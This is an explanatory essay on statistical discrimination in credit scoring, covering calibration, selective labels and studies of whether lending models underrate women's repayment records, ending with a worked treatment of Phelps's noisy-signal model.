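# Statistical discrimination and gender gaps in learned credit scores

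## What does it mean to score women below their repayment record?

Statistical discrimination means judging a person partly by the average of a group they belong to, because information about that person is imperfect. The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow set out the theory in the early 1970s to explain why employers with no ill will toward any group might still treat workers of different races or sexes differently. Like an employer, a bank has imperfect information about applicants. It cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it estimates the chance from what it can observe. Large lenders now leave nearly all of this estimating to statistical models, which produce credit scores. A credit score is either an estimate of how likely an applicant is to repay or a number that ranks applicants by that estimate.

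In some lending data, women default (fail to repay as agreed) less often than men with the same score. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern at a large American online lender. "The score is unfair to women" can describe several different facts about a set of loans, and the theory of statistical discrimination does not apply to all of them in the same way.

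### From a loan file to a decision

Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences*, describe the standard way to build a score and apply it to car loans that a European bank made between 2003 and 2009. The lender first fixes a definition of default; this bank counted a borrower as bad after two missed monthly payments in a row. It then gathers past loans whose outcome it knows, together with what it recorded about each borrower and purchase: marital status, income, years in the current job, the size of the deposit, the age of the car. It cuts each item into bands, and a logistic regression, the most common tool for the job, attaches points to every band according to how often borrowers in it defaulted, other things equal. To score a new applicant the lender adds up the points, *s*, and converts the total into a predicted default risk, *p*:

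p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In the version of the model that leaves gender out, every applicant starts at −7.52. With nothing added, the predicted default risk is about 0.05%, for example for a married borrower with a long-standing job, a nearly new car, a good deposit and a short loan. Being single adds 1.46 points, a deposit of a quarter of the price or less adds 1.26, one to four years in the job adds 1.21, and a loan of more than five years adds 1.66. An applicant with all four features has a total of −1.93 and a predicted default risk of 12.7%.

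The lender then applies a cut-off, the predicted risk above which it refuses the loan. With a cut-off of 10% (a figure chosen here for illustration), it refuses this applicant. If the same person asks for a loan of three years or less, the last 1.66 points no longer apply, the predicted risk falls to 2.7%, and the lender approves. Many lenders also use the score to set the interest rate. At the company that Coots and colleagues studied, software decides both approval and pricing with no human involved, so an overstated risk can lead to a refusal or a more expensive loan.

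### Three gaps that look alike

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a lender with a cut-off of 10%. In each row of the table, the two groups differ in only one way.

| What differs | Women's predicted risks | Men's predicted risks | Average predicted risk (women / men) | Approved (women / men) | Defaults if all 100 borrowed (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women have a lower average score | 50 at 4%, 50 at 8% | 100 at 4% | 6% / 4% | 100 / 100 | 6 / 4 |
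| Women have a lower approval rate | 50 at 4%, 50 at 12% | 100 at 8% | 8% / 8% | 50 / 100 | 8 / 8 |
| Women default less than predicted | 100 at 8% | 100 at 8% | 8% / 8% | 100 / 100 | 5 / 8 |

In the top row, the women are riskier borrowers on average, and the model predicts this correctly. Two of the fifty women with a predicted default risk of 4% default, as do four of the fifty with a predicted risk of 8%. The score matches their record, but it doesn't explain why they are riskier or settle whether anyone should do something about it. In the middle row, the two groups are equally risky on average, but the women's risks are more spread out. The lender refuses the fifty women whose risk is above the cut-off, and every prediction is again correct.

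The model scores women below their repayment record, the share of their loans that they repaid, only in the bottom row. Its predictions there imply that 92 of the 100 women will repay, but 95 do. A group that repays more often than predicted is *underrated*. Its average score and approval rate may look normal or even favourable. If the model had predicted a 6% default rate for these women and three of them had defaulted, they would have had better scores than the men and still been underrated.

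Neither approval rates nor default rates alone can show whether a model scores women too low. According to Coots and colleagues, the most common check on automated lenders is the ratio of one group's approval rate to another's, but a low ratio may reflect only a difference in creditworthiness. Default rates among borrowers can mislead too. In the middle row, the lender lends to the fifty women at 4% and to all hundred men at 8%, so women who borrow default half as often as men who borrow, although the model is accurate for everybody. In Andreeva and Matuszyk's car-loan data, 1.30% of the women and 1.82% of the men went bad. These women had the better repayment record, but that does not establish that any score was too low, because a model might have predicted exactly those rates.

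The property that the bottom row violates has a name, calibration within groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require that among the women with a predicted risk of 8%, 8% default, that the same holds for the men, and so on for every other predicted risk. In the notation of Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, lightly adapted, with *Y* = 1 for a default and *r* for any predicted risk:

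P(Y = 1 | score = r, woman) = P(Y = 1 | score = r, man) = r

Women are underrated at a predicted default rate *r* when the women given that prediction default at a rate below *r*. Their default rate must also be compared with that of men given the same prediction, because a lender may be too pessimistic about everyone. If it predicts 8% for women and men who both default at a rate of 6%, it underrates both, and there is no gender gap to explain.

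Calibration over all borrowers together is a much weaker property than calibration within each group, and a model can have it while still scoring women below their repayment record. Suppose 100 women and 300 men, roughly the mix in the car-loan data, all have a predicted risk of 8%. If 5 women and 27 men default, the total is 32 out of 400, exactly 8%, so the model passes the lender's overall check. Yet it overstates the women's risk by three percentage points and understates the men's by one.

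### Outcomes that nobody observes

The last column of the table gives the number of defaults if all 100 borrowed. A real lender never has that number, because people who do not get a loan have no chance to repay it or default. Lending data therefore have *selective labels*, meaning that the outcome is known only for applicants whom the lender approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to 2017 work on bail, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail prevents anyone from finding out whether that defendant would have returned to court.

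Lenders don't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, and those applicants can be the majority. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The default rate among borrowers is 4.2%. Among all applicants, it could be anywhere from 1.7%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have. At LendingClub, an American online lender, the 2012 records in *Hidden Tails* (2026) contain 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejections.

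Selective labels affect the three gaps unequally. A lender that knows its applicants' gender can compute the gaps in average scores and approval rates, because both measures cover everyone who applied. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves approval-rate gaps out of its analysis because measuring them doesn't require knowing who would have repaid. Measuring underrating requires that knowledge, which the lender lacks for applicants it rejected. In the middle row of the table, the lender turned away fifty women at a predicted risk of 12%, and if their true risk was 7%, its records will never show it. A finding that women are underrated is therefore primarily about women who got loans.

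### Dislike and inference

Economists separate two reasons for treating a group worse. Taste-based discrimination, a concept that goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1950s, comes from dislike. A lender who dislikes dealing with women refuses a woman at 8% but accepts a man at 8%, even though this loses some profit. In statistical discrimination, the lender wants only to be repaid but has little information about the applicant, and so relies on how the applicant's group has repaid on average. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, describe this as the product of valid statistical inference, and add that its victims may be no better off for that. When the lender is wrong about the group's average, economists call it *inaccurate* statistical discrimination. The lender reasons in the same way, but from a false premise, and the error harms the group.

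The definition relies on a contrast between the group's average and information about the individual, and that contrast is less clear than it seems. In 1975 the economist Lester Thurow defined statistical discrimination as judging people by the average characteristics of their groups rather than by their own. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) called this definition meaningless without answers to a few questions, including whether a person's age or test score is an "own" characteristic or refers to the population of people with that age or score.

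The car-loan model illustrates their point. An applicant's three years in her job are a fact about her, but the 1.21 points she gets for them come from the defaults of other people who had been in their jobs for one to four years. The statistician David Hand has made this argument about credit scoring in particular. As Andreeva and Matuszyk report it, the law condemns stereotyping by group and calls for an individual approach, but nobody can estimate a probability from a single individual observation. An applicant takes out this loan once and either repays it or does not, so a risk of 12.7% exists only as a frequency among many people.

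Narrowing the class of people may not produce a frequency that belongs to the individual. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) gives the example of Sam, whose insurer wants to know his risk of dying within a year. The insurer picks some variables, such as age, sex and smoking, finds the people in its records who match Sam on them, and uses their death rate. The answer depends on which variables it picked. Adding more variables does not obviously make the figure stabilize, and it shrinks the matching group until only Sam is left, with no frequency to measure.

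So "individual-level evidence" is a matter of degree. Evidence about an applicant is more individual when her file holds more facts that bear on repayment, and so fewer people match her. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines a well-qualified woman who protests, "Don't judge me by my group!", and argues that the problem is less the probabilistic reasoning than how little information the estimate uses. People also use the phrase in another sense. Andreeva (2023), in *The latest equality and anti-discrimination legal developments*, quotes a European civil-society organisation whose test is whether a person can choose the characteristic, as with lifestyle or behaviour but not age or sex. That is a moral rule about which facts a lender may use, and an estimate that follows it is still an average over other people.

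On this view, gender is one more entry in a borrower's file. In the example of 400 borrowers, adding it changes a woman's estimated default risk from 8%, the average for everyone with her file, to 5%, the average for women with that file. Both figures are correct group averages, and Hu bases an objection to calibration on this. The same woman may also be under thirty and self-employed, and women like that with her file might default at 11%. Because everyone belongs to many groups and only a perfect predictor is calibrated within all of them, calibration by gender cannot guarantee that a score of 8% is right for any particular woman.

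This seems correct about individuals, but it doesn't refute the claim about women as a group. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) observes that while nobody can measure one person's probability, anyone with enough data can measure the average in a large class, and a model whose predictions miss that average must be wrong. Somebody then has to defend the choice of which classes to check. Choosing gender is fairly easy to defend, since lending law already singles it out.

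### The puzzle

The theory has difficulty explaining why a lender would score women below their repayment record, because Aigner and Cain insist that statistical discrimination, properly understood, assumes accurate group averages. They argue that an employer who wrongly thinks one group more able will overpay its members and lose business to competitors who know better. Aigner and Cain find a theory based on mistakes even harder to believe than one based on dislike, since an employer who acts on dislike at least gets some satisfaction for the money he loses.

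If the cut-off is 7%, the lender turns away all the women with a predicted risk of 8% who default at 5%, although they are safer than its own rule requires. A rival could lend to them at a profit, and the first lender could find its error by counting defaults among similar women it had approved in the past. A bigger problem for the theory of statistical discrimination is that its simplest form predicts the opposite. If women repay better than men, a lender that relies on an accurate group average should raise a woman's score.

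Aigner and Cain acknowledge in a footnote that a wrong assessment could survive if all current and potential employers made the same one. This is easier to imagine in credit than in the labour market of 1977. Most developed countries forbid lenders to use gender in the decision, so even a lender that knows women repay better cannot use that fact in its model, and neither can its rivals. Lenders also don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Either condition could keep scores too low for years without anyone holding a false belief about women. The theory's simplest form also leaves out two things: Phelps's formula depends on how noisy the information about each group is as well as on the group's average, and in Arrow's version lenders' beliefs can change how borrowers behave.

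## Do credit models underrate women, and how can one tell?

To tell whether a model underrates women, a researcher needs the lender's prediction for each loan, the borrower's gender and the loan's outcome. Few people outside a lender have all three. American law stops lenders from recording gender on most loans other than mortgages, and lenders tend to treat their scores as trade secrets. Researchers have therefore developed several tests that need less data, and a lender can pass one and fail another.

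### Default rates, and how they can mislead

The most direct test compares the default rates of women and men who have the same score. The test needs many loans to rule out chance. If 100 women each have a true risk of 8%, the number of defaults typically varies by two or three between such groups, so five defaults would be ordinary luck. With 10,000 such women, 500 defaults instead of the expected 800 could not be luck.

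When the score is secret, the interest rate can be used in its place. A lender that prices by risk charges riskier borrowers more, so a woman and a man who pay the same rate should have roughly the same predicted risk. If the women at each rate default less often than the men, the lender has probably overestimated the women's risk. Coots and colleagues recommend this check to regulators, who can usually obtain interest rates and defaults even when they cannot obtain the score. The check depends on how closely rates follow predicted risk, and a lender may also set rates for other reasons.

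A cruder comparison, between all the women who borrowed and all the men who borrowed, can make an accurate model look biased, as the earlier example of women with more spread-out risks showed. It can also make a biased lender look generous. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk correctly but applies a cut-off of 8% to women and 10% to men:

| True default risk | Women who apply | Men who apply | What the lender does |
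|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 60 | Approves everyone |
| 7% | 60 | 10 | Approves everyone |
| 9% | 30 | 30 | Approves the men, refuses the women |

This lender refuses 30 women who are exactly as safe as 30 men it accepts. On average, 4.4 of the 70 women who get loans default (6.3%), compared with 4.6 of the 100 men (4.6%). Anyone who looked only at these two rates would conclude that the lender was too lenient with women.

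Economists call this the inframarginality problem. Marginal borrowers are those who only just got a loan, and everyone safer is inframarginal. The risk of marginal borrowers reveals the lender's cut-off, which is 7% for women and 9% for men in the example. A group's average default rate also depends on how many very safe borrowers it contains, which is unrelated to how the lender treats anyone.

Researchers can get around the problem in two ways, both of which go back to Gary Becker. They can look for a quantity that should be equal for every borrower, safe or risky, so that group averages become comparable, or they can try to identify the marginal borrowers and compare only them.

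### Comparing profits

Profit is a candidate for the quantity that ought to be equal. A lender that sets a separate interest rate for each borrower can expect the same return from safe and risky borrowers alike, because the higher rate makes up for the extra defaults. In a competitive market it should have to, since a rival could undercut any loan that earned more. Take a one-year loan on which defaulters repay nothing. A lender that predicts a default risk *p* and wants a return *g* charges the interest rate *r* for which

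(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1 + g

A lender that predicts a default risk of 8% and wants a return of 8% charges 17.4% interest. If only 5% of the women charged this rate default, the lender receives 0.95 × 1.174 = 1.115 for every unit lent, a return of 11.5%. The extra 3.5 points come from overstating the women's risk. If the loans had been priced accurately, they would have returned 8% whatever the mix of safe and risky borrowers among the women.

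The test depends on the lender pricing each loan individually. If a lender charges everyone the same rate, safe borrowers are more profitable than risky ones, and the inframarginality problem returns. A lender may also want a higher return for bearing more risk, which would make a riskier group more profitable without any error in the score. The test also leaves out people who never got a loan. Coots and colleagues give the example of a lender that turns away minority applicants at random but offers fair terms to the rest. Its profits would still be equal across groups.

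### Comparing marginal applicants

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, isolated the marginal applicants at a British lender whose loans averaged about £290 at annual rates above 600%. Its branches used a blind rotation to assign each first-time applicant to one of the loan officers on duty. The officer looked at the credit history, asked a few questions and decided on the spot. Some officers approved many more people than others. Because the rotation gave lenient and strict officers similar applicants, the additional borrowers whom the lenient officers approved were the marginal ones.

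Comparing strict and lenient loan officers shows how profitable marginal borrowers are. Suppose strict officers lend to 60% of their applicants and lenient officers to 70%, and the lender earns £160 per applicant from the strict officers' decisions and £190 from the lenient officers', counting refused applicants as zero. The extra £30 per applicant comes from lending to another tenth of the applicants, so the marginal loans earned £300 each on average. Repeating the calculation separately for women and men shows whether the officers held one group to a stricter standard, because that group's marginal borrowers will be more profitable.

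Dobbie and colleagues studied 45,507 loan applications handled by 254 officers, and measured profit from everything a customer later borrowed and repaid. Marginal immigrants earned the lender £570 more than marginal applicants born in Britain, so the officers had been much too strict with immigrants. Marginal women earned the lender £10 less than marginal men, with a standard error of £128. When the researchers accounted for nationality, age and gender together, the estimate became £119 more for women than for men, with similar uncertainty.

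The study interprets this as no bias for or against women. That is a fair reading, but the margin of error is wide. The estimated difference is £10, though women could plausibly earn the lender anywhere from £260 less than men to £240 more. For comparison, the average marginal loan earned £334. The results rule out a bias against women as large as the one against immigrants, but not a moderate one.

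Their explanation for the immigrants' treatment also suggests why women were not treated the same way. The officers' bonuses fell when loans went bad in the first few months and did not depend on later profit. Immigrants were more likely to default early than British-born applicants who were equally profitable in the long run. Women and men who were equally profitable in the long run did not differ in early default, so the bonus gave officers no reason to prefer men.

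All of this concerns human judgement. An automated lender has no strict and lenient officers to compare, and it always gives the same file the same decision. Unless the lender varies its cut-off at random, an auditor has to rely on scores, interest rates and profits instead.

### The audit of an American online lender

Coots and colleagues used all three of these. Their main data are 79,251 unsecured three-year personal loans that the lender made in 2019. They totaled each month's repayments by gender and calculated the internal rate of return, which is the annual interest rate at which the repayments, discounted back to the start, equal the sum lent. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Women and men paid almost the same average interest rate, 19.6% and 19.7%, but 10.5% of the women defaulted and 11.8% of the men. The 0.8-point difference in return is about $8 a year for every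 $1,000 still owed.

Could the lender have wanted this gap? It does demand higher returns from riskier borrowers, and it gave the researchers a sample of the curve it uses. The curve links the target return to the cumulative loss rate, the share of the loan that the lender expects never to get back:

loss rate = (1 / P₀) × Σ f(t) × (Pₜ − Rₜ)

P₀ is the sum lent, f(t) is the probability that the borrower defaults in month *t*, Pₜ is what she would still owe at that point, and Rₜ is what the lender would recover. The lender had set higher target returns for men on average and lost a larger share of the money it lent them, so accurate pricing should have made loans to men slightly more profitable. A higher return on women's loans would have been deliberate if women had been the riskier group.

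Shopping around is another possible explanation. If men compared more offers and took only the good ones, the loans they accepted would be cheap for their risk even if the score was right. In a separate set of 125,345 applications to this lender from 2021 to 2023, only about 15% of approved applicants took the loan. Coots and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a loan's return from its size, its interest rate and the borrower's estimated risk. They then used it to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan first requested. Men's loans would still have earned less than women's. This estimate is weaker evidence than the realised profits because it extrapolates from people who took loans to people who declined them, but it does not support the shopping explanation.

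The lender would not share its credit score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same inputs using XGBoost, a common machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. It was a *gender-blind model*, meaning it was trained and used without gender as an input, and they left out race as well. They tested its predictions on loans not used in training. The predicted default rates matched the actual rates for men but were slightly too high for women.

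Because the rebuilt model is not the lender's own, Coots and colleagues also looked at the interest rates the lender charged. At any given rate, women defaulted slightly less often than men. This check concerns the lender's own decisions, but it cannot distinguish an overstated risk from a higher mark-up. A lender with an accurate score would produce the same pattern if it charged women more because they were willing to pay more. Coots and colleagues count such a mark-up as discrimination in its own right, since it has nothing to do with creditworthiness. The rebuilt model is better evidence of whether the score is wrong, and they conclude from it only that miscalibration explains at least part of the profit gap.

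They then trained a second model that used race and gender. Its predictions matched the default rates of both women and men, but its overall accuracy was practically the same as the first model's. Accuracy is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.665 without race and gender and 0.667 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. A lender that monitored only the AUC would have no reason to suspect a problem with women's scores.

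Coots and colleagues predict that with the aware model, the lender would approve about 1.5 percentage points more of the women who apply and 0.5 points fewer of the men. Men's average interest rate would rise by 0.3 points and women's would hardly move. The women's average would include the newly approved borrowers, who would probably be among the riskier ones, and this could explain why it would not fall. These predictions are for adding race and gender together, and in the same simulation the approval rate for Black applicants, many of them women, falls by three points. The 1.5-point increase is therefore not the effect of gender alone.

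Two further limits apply to the whole study. The lender had no record of gender, so it estimated the probability of each borrower's gender from their first name, and it could not do this for 17% of borrowers. Misclassifying some men as women and some women as men usually makes a gap look smaller than it is. The audit also covers only the pricing of loans that the lender made, and the profits on those loans cannot be used to tell whether the lender wrongly refused women.

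### European loans with gender on file

Where lenders do record gender, researchers can use a simpler test. A gender-blind model gives the same score to applicants whose files differ only in gender. If a researcher adds gender to the model and it still helps to predict default, then women and men with otherwise identical files repay differently.

Andreeva and Matuszyk did this with the 79,386 car loans described earlier. In the model with gender, being a woman takes 0.457 points off the total. This means a woman's odds of default (the number of defaulters for each borrower who repays) are 37% lower than those of a man with the same file. The figure is imprecise because the training data include only 220 defaults by women, but even the low end of the plausible range, which runs from about 25% to 47%, is a clear difference.

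In the previous section, a lender with a cut-off of 10% refused an applicant with a predicted risk of 12.7%. In the model with gender, the predicted risk is 14.3% if the applicant is a man and 9.5% if she is a woman, so the lender would now approve her.

To estimate the effect on a whole pool of applicants, Andreeva and Matuszyk ranked customers with each model and simulated different rejection rates. They included only unmarried customers, after reviewers pointed out that in many couples the husband applies for both. At a 60% rejection rate, the gender-blind model accepts 46% of the unmarried women and 35% of the unmarried men. With gender included, the model accepts 55% of the women and 29% of the men. Overall accuracy again barely changed, with an AUC of 0.890 on the test loans for both models. The rejections are hypothetical, since everyone in the data had received a loan. The effect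 could also differ at a bank that rejected fewer people.

*Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) compares default and interest rates for women and men on a Lithuanian peer-to-peer platform, where individuals lend to each other and the platform rates the borrowers. In the raw data, men defaulted about 1.7 times as often as women. But the men were also younger, 34.7 years old on average against 40.2, and younger borrowers tend to default more. A regression on 9,707 loans therefore held constant the platform's credit rating, the borrower's age and education, and the size of the loan. Men's odds of default were still 37% higher than women's. A second regression found no detectable difference in the interest rates charged to women and men with the same rating, even though the women were less likely to default.

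The pattern held in nearly every rating category and was strongest in the risky ones. Income doesn't explain it either, since women on the platform earned less than men and defaulted less within every income band. Some of the study's more striking comparisons deserve little weight. Among borrowers paying 23% interest, for example, no women defaulted and 14% of the men did, but that difference may well come from a handful of loans. The study also had no information about households. A partner's salary can help a borrower repay, but neither the rating nor the regression includes it. If more of the women had a partner with a salary, that could partly explain why they repaid.

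### American credit scores and mortgages

Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang, of the Gies College of Business in Illinois, studied the credit scores of American subprime borrowers, whom lenders consider high-risk. According to *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025), women scored 6 to 8 points lower than men after the researchers controlled for payment history, amounts owed, length of credit history and other risk factors.

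That number does not measure the size of the error. A score that does not use gender gives the same result for the same inputs, so a gap that remains after the controls means that they miss some of what goes into the score, and whatever they miss might justify a lower score. The evidence of underrating is Liu and Liang's other result, that women generally had default rates equal to or lower than those of men with the same score. This is a weaker finding than the Lithuanian one because it includes equal rates. Liu and Liang also found that the scores predicted default slightly better for men than for women on most types of loan, which matters for Phelps's theory.

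Older evidence comes from mortgages. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, compared women and men who had taken out mortgages alone. The women had weaker credit profiles and paid higher interest rates, as Fortune's *Study finds women are charged higher rates for mortgages* (2016) reports, but they defaulted less with credit characteristics held constant. MBA NewsLink's *Women Better than Men at Paying Mortgages* adds that this was true of white, African-American and Hispanic women. The data covered 13 million women and 17 million men, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but the difference is tiny. *Women Are Better Than Men at Paying Their Mortgages* quotes the institute's example, in which a man has a 6% probability of default and a woman with the same characteristics has a 5.8% probability.

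### Lenders without the gap

None of this shows that credit models generally underrate women. The clearest counterexample is Lendingkart, an Indian small-business lender. Women's World Banking, a non-profit that promotes women's access to finance, audited Lendingkart's scoring model with the University of Zurich. *In a world of gender bias, Lendingkart's AI-based credit model stands apart* (Kelly, 2022) reports that women and men received similar scores, similar approval rates and nearly the same loan terms, and that they repaid at the same rate. It also reports that in the Indian market as a whole, 7% of men's loans had gone bad, compared with 4% of women's.

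One would expect similar scores and equal repayment from a calibrated model, but they do not quite prove calibration, because averages can agree even if the model underrates women at some scores and overrates them at others. Kelly's summary, published by the organisation that carried out the audit, gives no sample sizes and mentions that few women had applied. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any model trained on credit data will underrate women. Kelly attributes it to the company's effort to make its predictions as accurate as possible. That cannot be the whole explanation, because overall accuracy changed little when researchers corrected women's scores in the American and European data.

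On another platform, the bias favoured women instead. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, analysed 311,200 applications to an Asian company that lends about $450 at a time. Employees, not a model, decided on each application, and they approved women more often than men. Women did repay better on average, so some of this difference was justified. To find out how much, the researchers modelled the employees' decisions with separate terms for their beliefs about women's creditworthiness and for a preference for women. They could distinguish the two because many customers applied again. Employees should revise a belief about a new customer once they have seen how she repays, while a preference should persist. The researchers found that both the employees' beliefs and their preferences favoured women.

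For one month the company approved every applicant, so the researchers could see how applicants repaid even if the employees would normally have turned them down. Almost no other study has such data. The researchers used it to estimate that, among applicants who would repay, the employees' usual standards approved women about 9.7 percentage points more often than men. Without the preference for women, the difference would have been 6.9 points and the company would have earned more, so the employees had favoured women by more than women's better repayment could justify. Like the British study, this one offers little direct evidence about automated scores, although Hu and colleagues found that machine-learning models trained on the employees' past decisions were less biased than the employees.

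The best-known investigation of gender and automated credit found shortcomings in customer service and transparency, but no evidence of unlawful discrimination. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they shared their finances. Others reported similar experiences, and the New York State Department of Financial Services examined the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) concludes that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. In looking into individual complaints, the department found that spouses who shared bank accounts often had quite different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

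This clears the bank of treating women differently from men with the same file, but it doesn't show that the scores were right. A regression that compares women and men with equivalent characteristics will find no difference at any lender whose model doesn't use gender, because such a model gives identical files the same score. The Lithuanian platform passed this test, since its interest rates did not depend on gender, yet women there defaulted less than men with the same rating. To find out whether the Apple Card model underrated women, the regulator would have had to compare repayment by women and men with the same score, and its report contains no such comparison.

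### The size of the gap

The studies report their results in different units, but three can be roughly converted to a common one. The table shows the default risk of a woman comparable to a man with an 8% risk, calculated from each study's ratio of women's odds to men's.

| Study | Loans | What "comparable" means | Risk of a comparable woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreeva and Matuszyk | Car loans from a European bank, 2003–2009 | Same entries in the loan file | 5.2% |
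| *Gender as a Risk Factor* | Consumer loans on a Lithuanian platform | Same rating, age, education and loan size | 6.0% |
| *Women Are Better Than Men at Paying Their Mortgages* | American mortgages with a single borrower | Same credit characteristics | 7.7% |

There is no equivalent figure for the American online lender. Women there defaulted about a tenth less often than men while paying almost the same average interest rate. That would put a comparable woman at roughly 7%, but this estimate has all the weaknesses of a comparison of averages. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) reports that since 2021 Mexico's banking regulator has told banks to reduce the assumed default probability of women's personal loans by 4% when they calculate their reserves. This would lower an assumed probability of 8% to 7.7%.

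So the error ranges from very small to about a third of the predicted risk, and researchers have found it in several kinds of lending in Europe and the United States. There is also some evidence from Latin America. Chioda and colleagues cite research from Chile in which lenders were 18% less likely to approve women's loan requests than equivalent requests from men, even though women repaid at higher rates. At a Mexican credit-card company, they found that separate models for women and men would approve 12.3% of the women a joint model refused. However, *Gender as a Risk Factor* cites a study of a Chinese platform that found no significant effect of gender on default, and Andreeva and Matuszyk warn that whether women are less risky borrowers may depend on context and product.

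The same error in predicted risk can affect women very differently. A woman whose predicted risk is 3% gets her loan even if the model overstates her risk by a third, though she may pay a little more for it. A woman whom the error puts just above the cut-off is refused. The effect on approvals therefore depends on both the size of the error and how many women are close to the cut-off. That helps to explain why adding gender raised women's approvals by nine percentage points in the simulation with European car loans, where the lender turned away most applicants, but the predicted change at the American online lender was only 1.5 points.

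## Does Phelps's noisy-signal model explain the gap?

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compares an employer to a traveller in a strange town who never eats at the hotel because he thinks its restaurant is probably worse than the others. The rule makes sense if checking each restaurant takes too much effort, although he will sometimes miss a good dinner. An employer who judges applicants partly by their sex follows the same kind of rule. Phelps turned this idea into a formula that combines a decision-maker's information about a group with information about an individual member.

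A lender can use the same formula. The lender in the model knows each applicant's gender and uses it, unlike most real lenders.

### From a noisy signal to a prediction

Every applicant has a true creditworthiness, *q*, which the lender cannot see. It sees only a signal, *y*, such as a summary of her loan file:

y = q + u

The error *u* is random noise that averages zero and has nothing to do with *q*. It covers whatever makes a file misleading, for example a bill that went to an old address. Both *q* and *u* follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If α is the average creditworthiness in the applicant's group, the lender's best prediction, in the notation of Aigner and Cain, is

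q̂ = (1 − γ)α + γy, where γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

The weight γ is the signal reliability, the share of the variation in the signal that reflects true creditworthiness. The lender ignores the group when γ is 1 and scores each applicant at their group's average when γ is 0.

Suppose that women and men both have an average creditworthiness of 600, with a standard deviation of 50, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 25 for men and 50 for women. The signal reliability is then 2,500 / (2,500 + 625) = 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women. A man with a signal of 660 gets a prediction of 0.2 × 600 + 0.8 × 660 = 648, while a woman with the same signal gets 630. If both have a signal of 540, he gets 552 and she gets 570. The lender moves everyone's prediction toward 600, and moves women's further because their signals are less reliable.

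Phelps considers groups with different averages and groups whose signals differ in reliability. If only the averages differ, the group with the lower average gets a lower prediction at every signal. Women tend to repay better in the lending data, so a difference in averages would favour them. For example, if women averaged 620 and men 600, and the reliability were 0.5 for both, a woman with a signal of 600 would get a prediction of 610, and a man with the same signal would get 600.

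Reliability can differ between groups because one group's signals are noisier, as in the example, or because its members' qualifications vary more. Phelps gives more space to the second possibility. He assumes black applicants' qualifications vary more than white applicants', which would make a good test result from a black applicant more credible. Aigner and Cain find this assumption unappealing because the SAT, an American college entrance exam, predicts grades less reliably for black students than for white students.

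### Why accurate averages rule out underrating

In this model, a lender that knows each group's true average and signal reliability cannot underrate women on average, however noisy their files are. Women with a signal of 660 vary in creditworthiness, but their average is 630, and the lender predicts 630 for each of them.

The same argument works for default. Let the predicted risk at each signal be the share of women with that signal who default. Several signals may lead to the same predicted risk *r*. At each of them a share *r* of the women default, so a share *r* of all these women default:

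P(default | predicted risk = r, woman) = E[ P(default | y, woman) | predicted risk = r, woman ] = r

This is calibration within groups. The average prediction for women is also correct, because their signals average α and (1 − γ)α + γα = α. Refusals don't change the result, because the lender treats all women with the same prediction alike, so those it approves at a predicted risk of 8% still default at a rate of 8%. The proof doesn't depend on the bell curves. Noise therefore makes predictions less informative without making them too pessimistic on average.

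If the lender wrongly believed that women averaged 580 instead of 600, its prediction for each woman would be 10 points too low. This is half the error in the average, because the group average has a weight of one half in the prediction. Aigner and Cain, however, expect competition to eliminate such mistakes. They add that a persistent mistake would have the same effect on wages as a dislike of the group, so the statistical theory would explain nothing that dislike could not.

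### Who gets the loans

Noise does affect who is approved. Higher numbers are better on this scale, so the lender's cut-off becomes a minimum prediction. The table shows the results for the running example at three cut-offs.

| Minimum prediction | Women approved | Men approved | Average creditworthiness of approved women | Average creditworthiness of approved men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 87% | 81% | 609 | 615 |
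| 620 | 29% | 33% | 642 | 649 |
| 700 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 710 | 716 |

Women's predictions lie closer to 600 than men's, with a standard deviation of about 35, compared with 45 for men. A lenient lender therefore approves more women than men, and a strict one approves fewer. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch that extends this idea to hiring. When many candidates compete for few jobs, the probability that every job goes to the group with the more informative signals approaches 1.

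At all three cut-offs, the approved women would repay slightly worse than the approved men, because fewer of them have predictions far above the minimum. In the lending data, however, approved women repay better. If men had the noisier files, approved women would repay better than approved men, but women and men with the same predicted risk would still default at the same rate.

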